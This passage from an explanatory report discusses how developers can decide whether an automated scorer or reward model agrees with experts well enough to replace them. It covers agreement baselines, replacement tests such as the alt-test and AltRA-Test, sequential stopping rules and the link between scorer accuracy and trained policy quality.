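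A scorer could agree with the researchers more than 77% of the time. If the simple model held and all the researchers were equally reliable, 77% agreement among them would mean that each was right 87% of the time, so a perfect scorer would agree with each of them 87% of the time.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models against the benchmark's labels. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched about 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues describe as at the frontier on general benchmarks for AI agents.

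Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will typically score within about five points of 50%, and the luckiest of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. But both tests used the same small set of pairs.

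Baig and colleagues found that the order of the two proposals was one of two main reasons for the models' errors. Swapping the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts also scored worse, even though the team averaged each model's answers over both orders.

The other was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. Both the researchers and the models had been instructed not to focus on this, but when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

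Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs whose two items came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. That is a very small sample, but those pairs most resemble training, which compares answers to the same prompt. On pairs from different questions, a judge can get some right just by learning which questions researchers find interesting.

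Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the justifications that models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A scorer can raise its agreement with a small panel by learning its members' tastes, without getting better at judging research.

The 60% and 77% figures are not quite comparable because the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, while the models judged alone. Before discussion, and with unclear cases included, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. The benchmark supports the claim that models are bad at predicting settled, confident expert opinion, but it does not establish how a model compares with one researcher reading a proposal for six minutes.

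### Clear cases and ordinary ones

Limiting a benchmark to cases where an expert feels sure makes it more informative but less representative of the work it is meant to cover. In TASTE, experts were strongly confident after discussion in 18% of same-question comparisons, and only about 5% of all such comparisons also had a gap of two points. A scorer used in training would have to judge the other 95% too.

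Selecting pairs is still useful because it makes a good scorer easier to distinguish from random guessing. When experts agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time under the simple model, so even a perfect scorer would agree with them only 62% of the time, about 12 points more than random guessing would. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 10 points, nearly as large as that gap. On the selected pairs, the gap is 37 points.

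Failing on clear cases is therefore strong evidence against a scorer, but passing is much weaker evidence for it. A scorer might detect that a proposal repeats published work but be unable to predict which of two reasonable experiments will be more informative. Agreement on selected pairs also needs to be compared with a baseline from the same pairs. A developer who tested a scorer on ordinary proposals and compared the result with TASTE's 77% would hold it to a standard that the researchers did not meet on ordinary proposals.

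Baig and colleagues produced the proposals by having Claude Opus 4.6 grade many drafts and keep the ones it rated highly, so any weakness that a model could easily spot had probably disappeared before the researchers saw the text. This makes the test harder for models than judging a random sample of proposals. It may also make the test more realistic, because a policy trained against a model's verdicts will learn to remove the same weaknesses.

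The choice of scorer still matters on unclear cases, even though individual experts are close to guessing on them. If each researcher is right 62% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 researchers would be right about 90% of the time. Training on thousands of noisy expert labels can likewise recover the information they carry. A scorer's consistent bias toward, say, proposals that restate the question would not average out like this.

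A developer can test the scorer on a set of clear cases and on a random sample of ordinary ones, with two or more experts labelling each set. The clear cases test whether the scorer can do the task. The random sample gives the agreement rate to expect in use, but it needs far more items because a useless scorer and a perfect one have such similar agreement rates on ordinary cases.

### Experts and scorers in other fields

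Few projects publish both how well experts agree with one another and how well their scorer agrees with experts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports both for professional work products such as legal memos and slide decks. Zheng and colleagues report both for rubric verdicts on medical answers, as do Ouyang and colleagues (2022) for ordinary chatbot answers. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the report on a family of open medical models, compares two graders with a doctor but gives no figure for agreement between doctors.

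| Study | Measure | Expert with expert | Scorer with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Pairwise agreement | 73% | 72% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement, with half credit for some ties | 71% | 66% |
| Baig and colleagues | Pairwise agreement on clear cases | 77% | 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.76, 0.78 and 0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | Not given | 0.62 and 0.72 |

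The rows use different measures and different items, so only the comparison within each row means anything.

The InstructGPT figures from Ouyang and colleagues show that a reward model could roughly match its human baseline in 2022, at least when the humans were contractors judging everyday requests. The model agreed 72% of the time with labellers whose comparisons had helped to train it, and about 70% of the time with labellers it had never learned from. The human baseline also varied between groups, since a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time. Holding the main labellers to the researchers' standard probably reduced random disagreement, but it may also have encouraged them to make the same mistakes.

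The OpenAI experts who judged work products had a harder job. They came from 44 occupations and had to have at least four years of experience in their own. A comparison took more than an hour on average, because they had to open the files, read the request and decide whether the model's version or a human professional's was better. An automated grader built on GPT-5 did the same task. Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement between two verdicts H and A as

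agreement = 1 − |H − A|

Two judges who pick opposite winners score 0, and a judge who calls a tie when the other picks a winner scores 0.5.

The grader's 65.7% agreement is only five points below the experts' 70.8%, but that gap may understate how many more mistakes the grader makes. The simple model would put each expert's accuracy at 82% and the grader's at 74%, which would mean the grader makes about 45% more mistakes than an expert. These estimates are rough because the model ignores ties.

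The grader's average agreement with experts also overstated its reliability on some stronger models. Agreement was highest for weak models, because their work was easy to tell apart from a professional's and usually lost. It was lower for capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that language models favour their own output. A developer who trains a policy with a scorer from the same model family would be relying on the scorer where it was least dependable, and the problem would grow as the policy improved.

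Of the 220 public tasks, the team also left out 12 that the grader often could not handle. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI released it as a cheaper and faster proxy for human experts, but did not consider it a full substitute and still recommended comparison by human experts.

In medicine, automated graders have come closer to the baseline, perhaps because a rubric breaks a hard judgement into narrow ones. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, scored GPT-4.1 and individual physicians against other physicians' verdicts on whether answers met written criteria. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician on five of seven themes. However, the average physician is a lower standard than a good one, and agreement on narrow verdicts doesn't show whether the physicians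 who wrote the criteria left out something important.

Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for their Chinese benchmark. Separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians judged the same answers from 11 language models to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The macro-F1 between the groups, averaged over the 11 models, was 0.772. Used as a scorer, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.777 without special training. After the team trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 physician verdicts, it averaged 0.826.

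The trained judge therefore agreed with physicians more than the two groups agreed with each other. (The comparison is slightly loose, because the human figure is an average over models, while the judges' figures pool all the verdicts.) One explanation, given in the last row of the first table, is that a judge that learns from thousands of verdicts can average out individual physicians' mistakes and end up more accurate than any of them. Another is that it learned habits the physicians share, right or wrong. Simple memorisation can't explain the result, because the test answers came from models whose answers the judge had not seen in training. Macro-F1 can't distinguish the two explanations; that would require a check against something other than physicians' opinions, such as a published guideline or the patient's outcome.

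Eighty of the 90 physicians in the first group were residents, who are still in training, while the second group consisted of attending physicians and more senior doctors. All three judges agreed better with the first group. Agreement was 0.844 with the first group and 0.808 with the second for the trained judge, and 0.779 and 0.738 for GPT-5.1. A developer who wants to replace senior doctors should look at the lower figure for each judge, and ideally also at how well senior doctors agree with one another, which a comparison between the two groups does not measure.

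Agreement between the groups also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. The difference came largely from a minority of cases. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, more than 28% of cases had a macro-F1 below 0.6, compared with about 6% for the top three models. Zheng and colleagues found that many of these answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to an emergency department, and the physicians disagreed about whether these answers met the criterion.

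How often experts agree therefore depends partly on the answers they are judging. If training teaches a policy to write fluent answers that hint at the right advice without stating it, physicians may start to disagree more, and a scorer whose agreement with them falls from 0.80 to 0.72 may be no worse relative to the experts than before. If the policy's answers instead become easier for experts to judge, the scorer falls further behind the experts even when its agreement with them stays the same. An expert baseline measured once on other models' answers won't reflect either change.

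The missing baseline in the *HuatuoGPT-3* report matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues trained their models partly on rubric scores from an 8-billion-parameter grader, which they had trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts to save money. They then had a doctor label each of 200 verdicts on a trained policy's answers. The small grader's kappa with the doctor was 0.62, and GPT-4.1's was 0.72. Testing on the policy's own answers was good practice, and it showed that the small grader lost some agreement with the doctor in copying GPT-4.1.

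These figures don't show whether the small grader's kappa of 0.62 is good. Two physicians in the Japanese benchmark described earlier had a lower kappa, 0.51, on rubric verdicts, but the answers and criteria were different from those in *HuatuoGPT-3*, whose criteria may have been easier to apply. With only 200 items, the true kappa could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7, if the two labels were about equally common. Having a second doctor label the same 200 items would have provided a baseline for agreement between doctors, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the models.

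### Agreement among LLM judges

When experts are unavailable, developers sometimes compare several LLM judges with one another instead. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They wanted reward models that prefer answers supported by the legal passages provided, or a refusal when the passages are not enough.

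Legal experts wrote the 100 questions and reference answers. Four language models then wrote 2,400 answers, and an LLM judge labelled whether each one attempted to answer the question, was supported by the passages, was correct and was complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into 1,220 preference pairs. To check the labels, Franzone and colleagues had three other LLM judges repeat the labelling. Raw agreement among the four judges was 99.9% on whether the model had attempted an answer, 94% on correctness, 92% on completeness and 84% on support from the passages. When the team rebuilt the preference pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

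Most of that stability comes from the pairs that were easiest to label. In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the winner depended only on whether a model had answered or refused, and 99.8% of those kept the same winner. The other 263 pairs required a judgement about law or evidence, and by subtraction only about 62% of them kept the same winner. Most of the rest apparently became ties or dropped out. So even as a measure of consistency among LLM judges, the 91.7% figure is a poor guide to the hard cases.

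LLM judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with lawyers. Language models learn from overlapping data, and developers often train them on one another's output, so they are likely to share mistakes. All four judges could miss the same exception in a statute and agree on the wrong answer. The same problem limits a check in *HuatuoGPT-3*, where Chen and colleagues used three LLM graders to score one model before and after training and found gains of 21 to 23 points on *HealthBench* with each. This makes it less likely that the policy had exploited a quirk of one grader, but it could not reveal a weakness common to all three.

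Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among their judges does not replace validation by legal experts, and recommend having experts check a representative sample. But in about 78% of the pairs, the comparison depends on whether the model answered at all. Experts would learn far more about how well the judges assess legal content by checking mainly the 263 pairs where it does not.

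## Turning an agreement score into a decision to stop asking experts

Suppose a scorer agrees with experts on 74% of pairs, and the experts agree with one another on 76%. To decide on a handover, the developer still needs a rule that turns those figures into a yes or a no. Five kinds of rule are in use:

| Rule | Stop asking experts when | Does it measure agreement with experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The score passes a set number | Yes, but without a baseline |
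| Parity | The scorer agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other | Yes |
| Flat learning curve | More labels no longer raise the score | Yes, but only changes in it count |
| Stable predictions | Successive versions of the scorer give the same verdicts | No |
| Replacement test | A statistical test rules out a loss larger than a set margin | Yes, with an allowance for chance |

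### Fixed thresholds and parity

Whether 72% validation accuracy is good for a reward model depends on the expert baseline. Calderon and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because there is no universal standard for setting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), however, calls 68–75% good, and warns that a higher score often means the model has learned quirks of the labelling.

Developers can also apply a threshold to the wrong pair of judges. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark for reward models that assess AI agents. LLM judges scored attempts at a task, and two people then checked a sample of the resulting pairs. The two people's kappas with each other were 0.71 to 0.86, which the paper presents as confirmation that the labels were reliable. But these kappas are only an expert baseline, because two people can agree with each other while both disagree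 with the LLM judges.

Parity provides the missing standard: the scorer should agree with experts about as often as they agree with one another. InstructGPT's reward model would pass, since it agreed with labellers 72% of the time and they agreed with one another 73% of the time. But a small test makes parity easier to reach by luck. If the baseline is 75% and the scorer's true agreement is 70%, it will reach 75% in about 16% of tests on 100 pairs and 28% of tests on 30 pairs. A replacement test instead requires evidence that the scorer is good enough, which is harder to get from a small sample.

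### When more labels stop helping

To use a learning curve, a developer measures agreement with experts on a separate test set as training labels accumulate, and stops buying labels when the curve flattens. A flat curve means that more labels of the same kind no longer help this model, but the model may still be bad. For example, a model too small to follow a legal argument might level off at 60% agreement.

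Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014, first presented in 2009), object that this rule requires extra labels, when the purpose was to save them. They worked on active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people label next. Their alternative needs no extra labels because it compares models with each other. After each round of training, the new model and the previous one classify the same 2,000 examples, and the developer calculates kappa between the two sets of predictions. The developer stops labelling when the average kappa over the last three comparisons exceeds 0.99. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker chose kappa because the right cutoff for raw agreement varied from one dataset to another.

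On 11 datasets for tasks such as spam detection and finding protein names in text, the rule stopped after an average of 2,152 labels, compared with 28,509 for labelling everything. The average F1 score was about the same (81.7 against 81.3), though on one task it fell from 84.3 to 82.4. *Stopping Active Learning based on Predicted Change of F Measure* (2019) cites later work in which rules based on unlabelled data did better than rules based on labelled data.

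These results concern when to stop collecting training labels, and Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker state that stable predictions may be wrong. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher can make the same choices from one version to the next even though experts disagree with a third of them. Stable predictions can justify ending a labelling contract, but replacing experts with the model also requires comparing its choices with theirs.

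### The alt-test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. It works for any scorer that gives labels. The developer has at least three people label the same random sample of items, then checks whether the scorer represents the group as well as the group's individual members do.

Suppose three doctors and a scorer each choose the better answer in the same 100 pairs. To compare the scorer with Doctor A, the developer counts how many of the other two doctors agree with each of them on each pair. Say the scorer agrees with more of the other doctors on 12 pairs, Doctor A does on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the scorer does at least as well as Doctor A on 82% of pairs, and Doctor A does at least as well as the scorer on 88%.

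The scorer is six points behind Doctor A but much cheaper, so Calderon and colleagues subtract a cost allowance from the human's figure. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With the expert allowance, Doctor A's 88% becomes 68%, and the scorer leads by 14 points. A paired t-test gives a probability of about 0.006 that chance alone would produce a lead this large. With the same labels and the crowd-worker allowance, the lead would be only four points and the probability about 0.23, which is too high for the scorer to win the comparison.

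The developer repeats the comparison for Doctors B and C. Because each of the three tests could produce a false win, Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false, even when the tests depend on one another. With three tests and a 5% limit, the developer compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. If the p-values were 0.006, 0.015 and 0.20, the scorer would beat two of the three doctors.

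The winning rate is the share of people the scorer beats, which is 2/3 here. A scorer passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with three doctors it must beat at least two.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons between chatbot answers and the closest of the ten to preference-based fine-tuning. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that success at a task like labelling restaurant reviews will carry over to comparing chatbot answers.

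When the allowance was above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and when it was below 0.05, nearly every model failed. A developer who chooses the allowance after seeing the results can therefore usually decide whether the model passes.

Ties can also let a useless scorer pass. In one set of ratings of news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A scorer that always gave the top score would tie with the left-out expert so often that it would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. The problem matters most for rubric criteria that answers rarely fail, since preference pairs in random order have no dominant label that a scorer could always choose.

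The annotators in the test must also be good enough to serve as a standard. Weak annotators are easy to beat, so Calderon and colleagues ask developers to report how well the annotators agree with one another. If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting less qualified people and checking whether the scorer matches the expert better than they do. Badly chosen recruits make this version even easier to pass. Letting annotators skip hard items has a similar effect. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students took part in an alt-test and could discard any item they felt unable to judge, so the verdict applied only to the items they kept.

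Finally, each person has to label enough items, at least 30 for the t-test. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs. The individual tests had so little statistical power that the winning rate was uninformative, so the paper instead reported how often the model matched or beat the left-out person.

### AltRA-Test, for experts who label different items

Preference data often looks like that last case, with many people each labelling a few pairs. Omar and colleagues, a team that includes the three creators of the alt-test, designed AltRA-Test for it. Each item needs at least three human labels, but it doesn't matter who gave them. The procedure is as follows:

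1. Draw items at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. The same item can come up more than once.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure described earlier, over all these panels of three.
3. Replace one label in each panel with the scorer's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin. The result is the adjusted gap.
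5. Repeat several hundred times. The scorer passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero.

The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

margin = c × (3 / panel size) × (1 − human alpha)

Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1, which lets the scorer increase disagreement in a panel of three by at most 10%. The factor of 3 / panel size is there because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

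Suppose the human alpha is 0.50 with panels of three. The margin is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05. If the mixed panels have an alpha of 0.47, the loss is 0.03, and the central estimate of the adjusted gap is 0.05 − 0.03 = +0.02. If the gap varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.02, its 5th percentile is about −0.013 and the scorer fails. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the 5th percentile is about +0.004 and the scorer passes. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many items.

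Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 71 combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt for each dataset. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge's label raised agreement in the panel.

The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating persuasiveness. On MultiPref, where people rated how strongly they preferred one answer to another, the human alpha was 0.28. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33, and using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24, so a good result for one language model doesn't show that another will do well, even on the same task.

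One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test's results. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed. The other 36 were less accurate, and all failed. The test may be less dependable for preferences, because comparing two essays is a much less clear task than recognising a frog in a photograph.

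The two replacement tests, AltRA-Test and the alt-test, disagreed in 26 of the 94 cases where both could be run. They passed similar numbers of judges overall but differed on individual datasets. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alt-test passed none. On one about safe conversation, AltRA-Test passed four and the alt-test passed nine. There is no answer key to show which test was right. A developer should choose both the test and the margin before looking at the data.

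### When experts barely agree

AltRA-Test allows a larger loss when humans disagree more, so even random labels can pass if humans hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random scorer never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

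When pairs are in random order, an alpha of 0.2 means experts agree about 60% of the time. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on only 53% of ordinary comparisons before discussion, which gives an alpha of about 0.06. A scorer that passed AltRA-Test on those comparisons might be choosing at random. The developer would first have to find out why the experts disagree, and perhaps give them more time or clearer instructions.

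Experts may also disagree because they belong to groups with different standards. When Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group, scorers that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while those that followed the smaller one rarely did. They therefore propose that the developer run the test separately on each group's labels.

The conversational safety data had 123 annotators in 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the test on the pooled labels, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. All the failures were narrow, and testing each model on 13 groups makes a chance failure more likely, so the failures are a reason to collect more labels from those groups rather than proof of bias.

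A developer could use the same method for specialists and general practitioners, or for senior doctors and residents. It needs at least three labels per item from each group, so it is expensive to use with the scarcest experts.

### How many items to label

For an agreement rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 74% on 100 pairs is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 83%. Reducing the uncertainty to five points takes about 300 pairs, and reducing it to two takes about 1,850. These counts assume independent pairs, but pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, so 300 pairs from 50 rankings of four answers would leave an uncertainty of more than five points.

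The number of items a replacement test needs depends mainly on the loss it has to rule out. Suppose the scorer is exactly as good as the expert it is compared with, and that one of the two fits the reference better on 30% of items, as in the example with Doctor A. For an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level, the developer needs about 6.2 × 0.30 / (largest accepted loss)² items:

| Largest accepted loss | Items needed |
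|---|---|
| 20 points | 46 |
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 740 |

Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough for the alt-test. That advice fits an allowance of 0.2. They found that an allowance of 0.1 typically required about twice as many items, so a developer who wants to rule out a loss of five points can't rely on that advice.

Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items for AltRA-Test. In their main simulations, which used four possible labels, a scorer better than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while a worse one passed about 1% of the time. With only two possible labels, as in a preference pair without ties, a better scorer passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items. For preference pairs, 200 to 300 items is a more realistic minimum, which means 600 to 900 expert verdicts at three per item.

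### Testing again until the scorer passes

A test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of passing a scorer that is just bad enough that it should fail. If a developer checks the results at five evenly spaced points as labels come in and stops at the first pass, the chance of a false pass rises to about 14%. Five tests on separate items would raise it to 23%, but repeated checks raise it less because each one includes the earlier labels.

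Repeated checks are normal when building a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a human-labelled validation set as a sanity check after every round of data collection, which is harmless. Stopping at the first round that passed a significance test would have raised the false-positive rate above the test's stated level.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they look at a trial's results before it ends. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three sets of stricter limits for a trial with five looks at the data. Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires one below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's limit is very strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04. The last two have an advantage for a handover because a developer who waits for all the labels loses almost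 nothing, while an outstanding reward model can still pass early. Newer methods divide the permitted error according to how much data has arrived, so the looks don't have to be evenly spaced.

Some methods let the developer check after every label whether to stop. Abraham Wald published one in 1945, but *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that it may never reach a decision if the truth lies between the two hypotheses being tested. Modern versions are called anytime-valid because their error guarantee holds whenever the developer stops. They work like a bet against the claim that the scorer is inadequate.

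Suppose an adequate scorer must agree with experts on more than 70% of pairs, and the developer hopes that this one agrees on 80%. The developer starts with a stake of 1. Each agreement multiplies it by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the true rate is 70%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore accept the scorer as soon as the stake reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to reject the claim being tested (here, that the scorer agrees on 70% of pairs or fewer) when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate (here, 0.05). If the scorer really agrees with experts on 80% of pairs, the stake takes about 120 labels on average to reach 20. With a worse scorer, it will take longer or never reach 20, so the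 developer also needs a limit on spending.

An LLM judge can reduce the number of expert labels these tests need. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), judges label every item and people label a randomly selected subset, which is used to correct the judges' errors. However, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a result that such a correction saves at most half the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

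*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the developer stops once the estimate is precise enough. The reason for stopping doesn't affect a Bayesian estimate, given the developer's prior assumptions. But the decision can be invalid if the developer picks the next items based on earlier results, or if the model changes during the test. A developer who works through a file sorted by subject could also stop before reaching the hard part, so the items need shuffling.

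None of these methods automatically accounts for a developer retraining the scorer after each failure. Each version is a new scorer and needs its own test on fresh items. To limit the overall chance of a false pass to 5% over five versions, the developer could test each at the 1% level.

### Choosing the best of many scorers

Trying many scorers on the same test also inflates the best one's result. If 20 scorers each truly agree with experts on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 79% on a test of 100 pairs. In practice, scorers often get the same pairs wrong, which makes the effect smaller, but the best score still tends to be too high. One model tried with 20 prompts counts as 20 scorers.

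The proof that AltRA-Test limits false passes to 5% assumes that the developer chose the model and prompt without using the test items. The count of 95 passes out of 201 violates this assumption, because Omar and colleagues tried up to five ways of prompting and kept the best for each judge and dataset. The 71 passes with a single type of prompt are a better estimate. Of the 24 additional passes, some probably reflect better prompts and others luck.

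The usual remedy is to split the expert labels. A developer with 400 labelled pairs could choose among the 20 scorers on 100 of them, then test only the winner on the other 300. A continuous measure works better for this choice than counting passes, because with three experts the winning rate can take only four values. Calderon and colleagues suggest averaging how often the scorer does at least as well as each left-out expert. If no fresh labels are available, the developer can divide the 0.05 error rate by the 20 scorers and require a p-value below 0.0025, though few scorers will meet that threshold on 100 pairs.

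### Stakes and the size of the margin

The alt-test's suggested allowances are largest for experts, because experts are the most expensive annotators to hire. But developers tend to hire experts where mistakes are most harmful. A scorer for medical answers would get an allowance of 0.2 and a scorer for restaurant reviews 0.1, although a wrong judgment about a drug dose does far more harm than one about a restaurant. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes as a reason to choose a different allowance, and suggest that high-stakes fields require a winning rate above 0.5.

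The two tests also treat disagreement among experts in opposite ways. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance when experts often disagree, because their labels are then a weaker standard. In AltRA-Test, the margin grows with disagreement, from 0.01 at a human alpha of 0.90 to 0.08 at 0.20. A larger margin makes sense for matters of taste, but badly written instructions also make experts disagree, which makes the test easier for the scorer to pass.

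A developer can instead start with how much harm wrong verdicts would do. If the scorer will judge 100,000 pairs, each extra percentage point of error adds 1,000 wrong verdicts. For choices about tone, 5,000 more wrong verdicts may be acceptable if the scorer saves most of the labelling budget, but for drug doses, 100 may be too many.

When one kind of error is much worse than the other, it needs its own limit. If the danger is that the scorer approves unsafe answers, the developer can collect answers that experts consider unsafe and count how many the scorer misses. Even if it misses none out of 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 unsafe answers with no misses. A developer who can't run a test that large can keep experts on the items where unsafe answers are a risk and let the scorer judge the rest.

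### Replacing one expert or the whole panel

Both replacement tests measure whether a scorer can stand in for one member of a panel, but once it replaces the experts, the scorer judges alone. In AltRA-Test, the other two labels in each panel are still human, so the scorer's mistakes lower the panel's agreement less. The scorer is involved in only two of the panel's three pairs of labels, so a loss of 0.05 in the panel's alpha corresponds to a loss of about 0.075 in agreement between the scorer and an individual expert.

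The human alpha in the earlier case was 0.50. If the labels are choices between two answers in random order, the experts agree with one another on 75% of pairs, and a scorer exactly at the margin agrees with them on about 71%. Under the previous section's simple model, which assumes independent errors, each expert is right on about 85% of pairs and the scorer on about 80%.

If the developer had been using one expert per pair, replacing the experts with the scorer would raise the error rate from 15% to 20%. But many developers take the majority vote of three experts, which under the same assumptions is right 94% of the time. For them, the switch would raise the error rate from 6% to 20%, and even a scorer as accurate as a single expert would raise it to 15%. The scorer's labels are cheaper, so developers can partly make up for this by labeling many more pairs, but more labels only reduce the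 effect of random errors. Neither test can detect an error that the scorer shares with the experts.

A developer who relies on majority votes can test for this loss directly by having five experts label each test item. The developer takes the majority vote of three of them, then compares how often that vote and the scorer each agree with the other two. The difference estimates what the developer would lose by replacing the three-expert panel with the scorer. The test requires two more labels per item than the panel alone.

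## Whether higher agreement leads to better trained models

A scorer that passes a replacement test agrees with experts about as well as another expert would, but the developer wants a policy that writes better answers. To check whether higher agreement leads to better policies, researchers have trained many policies, each with a different scorer, and compared the results with the scorers' accuracy. They found that accuracy identifies bad scorers well but is much less reliable for ranking decent ones.

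### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Having experts judge dozens of trained policies would be expensive, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models in place of experts in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect imitations of it, which gave 90 combinations.

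The team used the scorers in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt (here, 1,280) and the scorer picks the one it rates highest, leaving the policy unchanged. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm like GRPO, changes the policy. A second network predicts the policy's expected score, and PPO makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

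The measure of success was

share of possible gain = (true reward after using the imitation − true reward at the start) / (true reward after using the truth itself − true reward at the start)

If optimising for the true reward would raise it by 2 points and optimising for the reward model raises it by 1.5, optimising for the reward model yields 75% of the possible gain.

More accurate reward models tended to capture a larger share of the possible gain, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results, and picking the most accurate one did not guarantee the best policy. The PPO figure is also uncertain. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.48 for the same reward models, again without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With a moderate penalty, it was 0.67.

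This setup probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it is in practice. Flipping labels at random produces mostly random errors, whereas a real scorer is more likely to have consistent biases, such as scoring long answers too highly. When the team instead varied the reward models by training them on different portions of the data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the models' accuracies were so close together.

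### What accuracy would imply if errors were only noise

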